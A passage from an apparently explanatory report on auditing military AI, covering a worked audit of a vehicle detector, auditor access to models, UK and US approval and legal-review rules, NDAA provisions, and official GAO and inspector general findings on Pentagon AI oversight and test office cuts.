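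Many of the questions in GAO's framework begin "to what extent", and GAO sets no pass marks. This makes the framework usable for anything from tax software to drones, but two auditors could reach different verdicts from the same evidence. Defence auditors have to add their own thresholds, such as the army's requirement for 90% recall.

Some of GAO's advice also fits civilian systems better than military ones. GAO suggests that a model for recognising objects may need less frequent monitoring than one for detecting phishing emails, because the appearance of objects rarely changes quickly, whereas fraudsters adapt. Enemy tank crews also adapt, by changing how their vehicles look, so an auditor should treat a model that detects military vehicles like the phishing model and expect it to need more frequent monitoring.

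### An audit from start to finish

Suppose auditors examine the vehicle detector after its first summer in service. An official had approved version 2 for the northern sector from April to September, but the approval would lapse if patrols reported vehicles under camouflage nets.

The auditors first set the scope and criteria. They will examine one version of the detector over six months of use in one sector, and ask whether it found at least 90% of vehicles and whether the programme kept to the conditions of its approval. They give the programme these criteria before they see any evidence, so that neither side can change them to suit the results.

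The auditors then ask for the model file, the data and model cards, the datasets, the raw test results, the contract, the change log and the ground station logs. They need the raw test results to check how any summary of them was produced. They also record what the programme refuses to hand over or can't find, since a missing change log, for example, is itself a finding.

They then check the cards against the data. The model card lists 1,000 test scenes, and the auditors trace a random sample back to the original flights. If 20 of the 1,000 scenes were also in the training video, a sample of 50 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 about a 96% chance. With both datasets, the auditors could use software to compare every scene.

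The ground station logs are just as useful. They might show, for example, that one station in six ran version 1 until July. Even an accurate model card for version 2 would then describe a model that some analysts didn't have.

Re-running the tests takes two steps. First, the auditors run the same model on the independent testers' 300 scenes, where it should again find 282 vehicles. If it finds 261, then the model file, the alarm threshold or the scenes must differ from those in the test report. An exact match would show that the testers reported their result correctly, but the auditors would still know nothing about performance on patrol. (A language-model agent rarely gives identical results twice, so its auditors would compare failure rates over many runs.)

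For the second step, the auditors ask experienced analysts to search a random sample of the summer's patrol video without seeing the detector's boxes. The analysts find 200 separate enemy vehicles, and the detector had marked 164 of them, or 82%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 87%, so chance can't explain the shortfall from 90%. The true figure may be lower, since people also miss vehicles under nets.

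Interviews help explain results like this one. Analysts say enemy crews began using nets in June and say they reported the change by telephone, but the programme office has no record of the calls. The auditors interview people separately and look for documents that support each account, because people misremember and sometimes protect their colleagues.

American government auditors normally build a finding from four elements:

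- Criterion: the detector should find 90% of vehicles, and its approval lapses if patrols report nets.
- Condition: it found 82%, and units went on using it for three months after the first report.
- Cause: nobody had the job of passing patrol reports to the programme.
- Effect: the detector left 36 of the 200 vehicles in the sample unmarked.

The cause is the element auditors most need to get right. If they missed it, the programme might retrain the model on vehicles under nets but leave the reporting gap in place, and the next change in enemy tactics would also go unnoticed. Here the auditors would recommend testing the detector on covered vehicles and naming an officer to receive the reports.

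The audited body then sees a draft and replies. It can accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation, and GAO normally prints the reply in its report. The programme might object, for example, that the sampled video came mostly from one valley where nets were unusually common. The auditors should check whether that is true and correct the finding if necessary.

Auditors have to follow up on their recommendations because a programme can easily agree to one without acting on it. GAO keeps a recommendation open until it has evidence that the body has acted, although it can't force anyone to act. For the detector, a memo announcing a new reporting procedure would be poor evidence. A log of the reports that the named officer had received and answered would be much better.

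### What each level of access can reveal

How much auditors can find depends on what the developer lets them see.

| Access | What auditors can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the system performs on inputs they choose | Why it fails, and whether their test images were in the training data |
| Weights (the model's parameters) and data | Attacks that queries would probably miss, leakage, wrong labels | What the developer tried and discarded |
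| Development records | How many versions the developer tested, which faults it knew about, why it chose its measures | Whether the records match the system's behaviour, unless auditors also test it |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need wider access because those with only black-box access can find some failures but struggle to explain them or rule out others. Auditors who have the weights can run stronger attacks and retrain the model slightly to see whether it still has abilities that its developer tried to suppress. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results.

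An auditor who has the weights of the simple linear detector described earlier can immediately identify the most damaging change. With only query access, the auditor has to alter one input at a time and watch the score, which takes 101 queries for 100 inputs and 10,001 for an image 100 pixels square. If the system shows only "alarm" or "no alarm", most of those queries reveal nothing.

Some faults come from decisions the developer made before training. GAO describes an American health-care model that scored patients to identify those who needed extra help. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, although the model did not use race. The developers had trained it to predict spending on care, as a stand-in for need, and Black patients tended to spend less at the same level of need. An auditor who could only query the model would have seen plausible scores. Researchers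 needed data on patients' health to find the gap, and the developers' choice to predict spending explained it.

Developers object that giving auditors wider access could leak their trade secrets or the model itself, which is a serious risk with a military model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

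Black-box audits are still useful because they are cheap and need little cooperation from the developer. A failure that an auditor finds with queries is real, so these audits can justify rejecting a system, but they are a poor basis for approving one whose failures could kill people.

### Writing access into contracts

Auditors can rarely get this access unless the buyer asked for it before signing the contract, because the supplier has little reason to grant more afterwards.

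As mentioned earlier, the Department of Defense manual has testers help to write contract terms on access to the developer's data, models and training methods. Its list of terms also includes access to:

- the developer's computing environment and the network on which it tracks versions
- documents on safety, on software and hardware, and on mission performance
- software emulations, and the documents that specify how parts of the system exchange data.

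The manual only requires testers to "inform" the contract on these points, so the list is a starting position for negotiation. A separate, firmer rule requires the programme manager to ensure that the test team has the developer's datasets, the trained models and the associated data rights. A manager whose contract did not provide for these would find it hard to comply.

These rules have two gaps. They give access only to testers, so an outside firm would need its own terms. They also exclude generative AI, so the army has no official list of what to demand from the supplier of the fuel-planning agent's language model. GAO gives less detailed advice, but it has neither gap. GAO recommends that any public body buying AI have contracts that allow enough access to data, models and parameters for oversight and auditing.

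British teams have more discretion. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's directive, JSP 936, contracts "should consider" access to data and algorithms as well as the finished models, and should make clear who owns them. Teams also have to assess foreign export controls, which could stop the ministry from changing or even running a model it has paid for.

An auditor also needs a security clearance to see classified material, and a contract can't grant one. A firm without clearance might see the detector's unclassified test video but not the patrol logs, and it should then state in its report that the audit covers the model and not the fielded system. Cleared auditors can see both, but the public may get only a summary of their findings.

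### The British approval steps

JSP 936 relies on assessment and approval inside the Ministry of Defence. For example, the British army might want to connect the vehicle detector to a missile, with an operator confirming each target.

The team must take legal advice at the start and identify everyone the system could affect, including civilians and the people it would target. It then assesses the ethical risks by combining the likelihood of each harm with its impact. The resulting rating determines how senior the approving person or committee must be. AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses. The team must repeat the assessment if the project changes enough to alter its risks, and the ministry must halt a system whose risks become unacceptable.

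A weakness of the rating is that it assumes the safeguards work as intended. Suppose the detector draws 100 wrong boxes a week and the team expects the operator to reject 95 of them, letting five through. If tired operators reject only 60, then 40 get through, and the project may have needed approval from someone much more senior. An auditor should therefore test the safeguard before accepting the rating.

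When an AI system moves from development into operational use, the Responsible AI Senior Officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. For AI developed abroad, the officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and the system needs a statement of ethical assurance.

Each defence organisation's executive board sends a yearly statement of assurance to the ministry's second most senior civil servant, and the evidence behind it must be auditable. The directive recommends but doesn't require that large or ethically risky projects have an ethics manager, who may also be in charge of safety or quality, and some form of independent ethics assurance. It doesn't require an audit from outside the ministry.

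### The American review of autonomous weapons

In the United States, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator normally needs approval from senior officials under Directive 3000.09. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis of recent defence legislation, set out who takes part:

| Official | Before formal development | Before fielding |
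|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Yes | Yes |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Yes | Yes |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Yes | No |
| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | No | Yes |

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to control every shot. A commander could study the area, decide to launch the weapon and then leave it to operate by itself.

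Senior review is closer to a decision than to an audit, because the officials depend on evidence that testers have gathered. The officials also all work for the Pentagon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review described below.

Congress therefore requires the Pentagon, under section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, the weapon and the expected duration. According to Lawfare, a legal and security publication, the section also gives Congress a view of the department's legal analysis. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send a new notice if it extends a waiver beyond the expected date.

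Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on whether it counts as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what the term means, and calls for an update. A programme could avoid the review by describing a weapon as under human control, even if the operator approves targets so quickly that the approval is a formality. Auditors could check for this by measuring how long operators take to decide and how often they refuse.

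The review may soon change. The president ordered a revised directive in June 2026, and it is overdue. Congress was considering its own rules that summer. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House draft would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and stop the use of force. The Senate draft was more detailed but did not address the waiver.

### Legal review under Article 36

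Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of each new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so one review at the end isn't enough.

The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol, and British military lawyers carry out the reviews. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though Pentagon policy still requires a legal review of new weapons.

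Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For a learned system, the answer to the last question depends heavily on test results. A lawyer who saw only the vehicle detector's 89% precision on test video might approve a missile that relied on it, without knowing that more than half of the detector's alarms would be false in a quiet sector.

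The treaty doesn't specify how much a weapon must change before it needs another review. Repainting a missile clearly doesn't require one, but retraining its AI model might, because that can change which targets the missile selects. It is sensible to have lawyers approve a particular version for stated conditions, and review it again whenever the evidence behind their approval no longer applies.

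Decision aids are harder to classify. The vehicle detector on its own only marks parts of an image for an analyst, so a state could argue that it is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare. But if commanders routinely strike whatever it marks, its errors have much the same effect as a weapon's. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders can seldom tell which decision aids a government counts as weapons or means of warfare.

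### What the 2026 defence act requires

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems against a common standard (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). A team from across the department must write the standard, which has to cover performance, documentation, testing, ethical principles and security. It must also explain how the department can use assessments by other federal agencies, which could reduce repeated testing.

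| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose the organisations that will lead on each area of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team, after naming a successor |

By early December 2026 only the first deadline had passed, and there appears to be no public confirmation that the team exists. Congress should receive a briefing within 30 days after each of the first four steps is completed. A missed deadline doesn't start the 30 days, so no briefing would be due if the Pentagon never set up the team.

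Basumallik and colleagues object that the law sets no performance thresholds and leaves important terms, such as "governance structures", undefined. They accept that standards written into law could soon be out of date. They also think the timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI. The Pentagon's target of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release makes the mismatch worse, since several generations of models could enter service before the framework exists.

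The definition of a major system is narrow. A system counts only if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or the department's other work, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily meets the user threshold, but a vehicle detector used by 40 analysts doesn't, even if its mistakes could get people killed. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

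Independence is another weakness. By law, the head of CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office, leads the team, so the office that runs Maven will help write the standard for judging it. The act makes the Secretary of Defense responsible for the assessments but doesn't say who should carry them out. If the programmes assess themselves, the results won't be useful as audits, and GAO or the inspector general would still need to check them.

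### What NATO has adopted

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They resemble the American and British principles, and the UK Ministry of Defence describes its own as closely aligned with NATO's. All three sets are too general for an auditor to use as pass-or-fail criteria.

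NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is meant to make them more practical. When JSP 936 came out in November 2024, the board was developing advice on managing risk and a certification standard for responsible AI. No finished standard appears to be public.

A common standard would be most useful when allies share systems. If the British army borrowed an American vehicle detector today, the American cards and test results would save it a lot of work. But a British officer would still have to decide whether the detector met British policy, and British testers would have to test how well it worked with British cameras and analysts.

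## What official audits have found

Since late 2024, auditors have published four major reports on how the Pentagon manages AI or oversees weapons testing, and the UK Ministry of Defence has published one about itself. These reports are some of the best public evidence on whether defence organisations follow their own rules.

### Ten AI uses across the Pentagon

The most recent is the October 2026 report by GAO on Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI use each. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives these results:

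| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Will anyone monitor the system's outputs continuously after fielding? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Do any of the system's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Has the component set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine had |
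| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | Seven had |

The tenets are six priorities that the Pentagon set in 2021 for putting its ethical principles into practice.

Components seem to have found it easier to set up oversight bodies than to identify risks. Nine had at least started setting one up, but only six respondents said their offices had identified operational risks. The other four offices would struggle to plan a good test without knowing which risks to test for.

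The missing requirements could cause similar trouble. If none of a system's requirements covers switching it off, for example, it could pass every test without anyone trying to switch it off. But the answers don't show that any of the four systems is unsafe, because a team could have set a sensible target for recall without connecting it to the tenets.

The three respondents who didn't know about monitoring may have been the wrong people to ask. But if the person answering for a system can't say whether anyone will monitor its outputs, its users may not know whom to tell when it starts to fail.

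GAO warns that the ten uses can't represent the whole department. CDAO officials had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 but thought the true number was probably higher, and nobody can draw a proper random sample without a complete list. Even if GAO had chosen its ten at random, finding continuous monitoring in seven of them would be consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 40% to 89% across all uses. The survey also ended about five months before the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, so it can't show what the strategy changed.

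Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) describes obstacles that some components reported. According to an Air Force response, suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Auditors would have the same problem. According to a Marine Corps response, Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where many of the most sensitive systems are likely to run. Each complaint came from a single component, so neither shows how common the problem is.

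### Staff, meetings and unfinished work

A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts at CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that CDAO had filled only three by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring.

GAO describes a federated arrangement in which CDAO provides guidance and the components apply it. The three central staff are therefore not expected to review all 378 systems, which would be too many for them. A shortage of central staff matters mainly because each component may have to work out its own methods.

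The council that should help components share those methods did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, officials in four components had problems that they thought collaboration would have eased, according to Bot Mutiny. The Air Force, for example, found it hard to learn from other components' practices while building its own oversight. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

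In April 2026, CDAO's records also listed 29 of the 64 tasks (45%) in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI as unfinished. This is a crude measure of progress because it weights easy and hard tasks equally. One of the first tasks that components completed was naming or hiring people to lead their Responsible AI work, which was presumably easier than many of the others.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to both by email. In an earlier report, GAO had recommended that CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but had provided nothing further by September 2025. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out such earlier recommendations.

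### Thirteen AI purchases

Many of the problems auditors find start with a contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases by four federal bodies, including four by the Pentagon. The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials involved.

GAO chose purchases that varied in type of AI, type of contract and stage of development, so they don't represent federal purchases in general. It picked the four Pentagon purchases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Most federal departments have to publish a list of their AI uses, but the Pentagon doesn't have to, which makes it harder for outsiders to see what GAO left out.

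None of the four bodies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, because their policies didn't require it. GAO's examples of useful lessons include contract terms on data rights and testing. Suppose one army team forgets to ask for the vehicle detector's training data, and so can't check whether any of it leaked into the test set. If nobody records the mistake, the next team to buy a detector could easily repeat it. All four bodies, including the Pentagon, agreed to change their policies.

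GAO also found that suppliers sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had set no specific requirements for it. Testers at those agencies have to decide what counts as success after the product has arrived, and the supplier may press them to choose measures that favour the product.

Some agencies buy AI as a continuing service rather than a product. If the model stays on the supplier's computers, the buyer may struggle to tell when the supplier changes it, or to repeat an old test on the same version.

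### The inspector general's report on CDAO

The Pentagon's inspector general planned to examine both CDAO's policies and its AI products, but dropped the products after finding that basic policies were missing. The resulting *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s ...* (2024) covers only strategy and policy. It draws on documents and interviews with officials from four offices.

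CDAO's charter, the directive that sets out its powers, was due by 1 June 2022 but was still a draft two years later. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organisations that had merged to form CDAO, and the draft policies would have replaced or cancelled only six of those documents. CDAO and the department's Chief Information Officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about who was responsible for some of it.

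The inspector general concluded that, without these policies and a plan for carrying out the 2023 AI strategy, the Pentagon might not be getting the full benefits of AI. CDAO agreed that the benefits might be falling short, but not that the missing plan was the reason. It replied that its staff were already following written guidance, and that the department's separate organisations were a more likely cause of uneven AI use. The inspector general rejected that explanation for lack of evidence, but had little evidence for its own. The evaluators showed that documents were late, but did not measure whether any AI system worked less well as a result.

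CDAO's reply dates the guidance to March 2023, nearly eight months before the Pentagon published the strategy that the guidance was meant to implement. The year may be a mistake for 2024, when the head of CDAO reviewed a draft.

Some of these findings are now out of date. CDAO produced its implementation plan before the inspector general published the final report. CDAO also now seems to have a charter, since GAO refers to one in its October 2026 report. The inspector general promised only to consider a later evaluation of CDAO's AI products.

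### Britain's report on itself

The UK Ministry of Defence based its October 2025 report on statements from its Responsible AI Senior Officers. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the steel company Sheffield Forgemasters, have such an officer. This is a self-report, because the ministry is describing its own progress and relying on the people in charge of achieving it.

The ministry says its work on responsible AI is at "a formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI. The report gives few other figures, and omits the number of AI systems in use, projects that officials refused, and incidents. Readers therefore can't check its claim that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity". The summary mentions the report's recommendations, but the published text doesn't list them.

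The ministry's admissions are more believable than the praise, since it had little reason to exaggerate its own problems. It admits that experts are in short supply, that some organisations lack the maturity to be "intelligent customers", and that it is still turning broad policy into guidance for particular uses.

The ministry gets some outside criticism through its AI ethics panel, which includes academics, people from industry and critics from civil society. The panel had met ten times by October 2025. It advises on draft policies and reviews real cases, but this is different from checking whether the officers' statements are true. Because those statements must rest on auditable evidence, an outside auditor could check a sample against the records.

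### Cuts to the operational test office

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) covers weapons in general. It matters for AI because the operational test office oversees how the armed services test the AI-enabled systems on its list. In May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office.

The size of the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office depends on whether they are measured in authorised posts, some of which may be vacant, or actual staff. A letter from members of the Senate and House armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites GAO for a fall from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* reports that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before Hegseth's order, which limited it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

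| Comparison | Before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, as cited in the letter | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Authorised civilian posts, adding up GAO's table by unit | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Civilians on staff, compared with the new limit | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| All staff, compared with the new limits | 94 | 46 | 51% |

GAO's table may add up to 89 rather than 126 because it leaves out units that the reorganisation abolished. The 76% cut is accurate for posts but overstates how many people left. By January 2026 the office had recovered some of the loss and had 45 authorised civilian posts.

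The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Staff cuts explain at most part of the drop. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office removed others because it decided oversight was no longer necessary.

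In February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts (about 14%) on the middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding new equipment quickly, even though Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The law doesn't explicitly put these efforts under the office's oversight. There is no figure from before the cuts, so it is unknown whether the cuts reduced the number of these efforts on the list.

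Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. The office abolished two directorates. The one that handled emerging technologies was probably the more important loss for AI. But the office gained new units for cyber and space, and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

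### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which set the 30-day target for new commercial models, calls for an "AI first" force and puts the department on a wartime footing. It also affects what the Pentagon means by Responsible AI. According to GAO, the department is now to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A model could meet that condition without being more accurate or better tested.

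Hegseth had already argued for speed in his memo ordering the cuts to the operational test office. He said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the fielding of the best systems, and he projected savings of more than $300 million a year. In November 2025 he made the argument more broadly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He meant that the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases if troops get useful weapons sooner.

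This is a reasonable argument, because troops can die while a good system waits for approval. Suppose analysts find 60% of enemy vehicles unaided. A new detector has an 80% chance of raising that share to 90%, and a 20% chance of having a hidden fault that lowers it to 40% because analysts stop searching for themselves. Testing takes six months, and by the end developers have fixed any fault.

| Choice | First six months | Afterwards |
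|---|---|---|
| Field now and never test | 80% on average | 80% on average |
| Test first, then field | 60% | 90% |
| Field now and test at the same time | 80% on average | 90% |

The 80% average is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%. For the first 18 months, fielding the detector without testing gives a better overall record than testing it first. After that, testing first gives the better record. An impatient commander would therefore be right to skip testing in a short war. But fielding the detector while testing it is at least as good as either alternative throughout, and this requires testers as well as speed.

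If the hidden fault made the detector label ambulances as tanks, and commanders were striking whatever it marked, the average would be a poor guide and testing before fielding would be much easier to justify.

Critics of the cuts worry mainly about independence. Congress created the operational test office in 1983 after scandals over weapons tests, and had it report directly to the Secretary and to Congress, independently of the armed services. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". According to the letter published by Senator Warren's office, losing its senior civilian deputies weakened the test office's standing with the military leaders who run weapons programmes. Those deputies ranked roughly level with a two-star general, according to Military Times. The test office's director is trying to upgrade the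 more junior posts that replaced them.

The letter's signatories also ask for the analysis behind the cuts and the savings estimate, and write that the Pentagon had provided no justification by May 2026. Congress had separately ordered a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, and the office missed the deadline. Without the analysis the signatories requested, outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon had good reasons for the cuts.

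Involving testers earlier could ease the conflict between speed and independence. In December 2025 GAO urged the Pentagon to give testers a say in acquisition plans and to test in repeated rounds with regular user feedback. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August 2026 letter, it had not yet addressed any of them. A tester consulted early on the vehicle detector could have asked for winter video before the developer finished filming.

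### What the audits can and cannot decide

Auditors can establish whether an office lost staff positions, a council met or a policy was late. They have more trouble establishing whether fielding systems faster prevents more harm than weaker testing causes, which is the central question in the dispute.

The strongest warning is of an increased risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults. The letter presents this as GAO's finding, but GAO's summary attributes it to the office's staff, who know the work best but also have an interest in defending their office. Military Times points out that GAO identified the risk but did not confirm a case of it happening.

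The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because fewer testers will usually find fewer faults. If one programme in five had a serious fault and the office found every one among the programmes on its list, it would report 53 faults with 265 programmes listed but only about 35 with 173, even though the weapons were no safer. Auditors could learn more by comparing the faults that units discover after fielding in programmes the office oversaw with those in similar programmes it did not.

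None of the five reports involved testing a fielded model. The auditors and officials examined management using surveys, interviews, staffing data, contracts and policy documents. There may be no public audit that has tested a defence model in service, although a classified one could exist. CDAO's medical red-teaming exercise tested models, but it used fictional cases and was a search for faults rather than an audit.

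The operational test office's unclassified annual reports used to give the public some findings on how major weapons performed in tests. According to Senator Warren's office, the test office's website no longer carried any of them by 31 July 2026.
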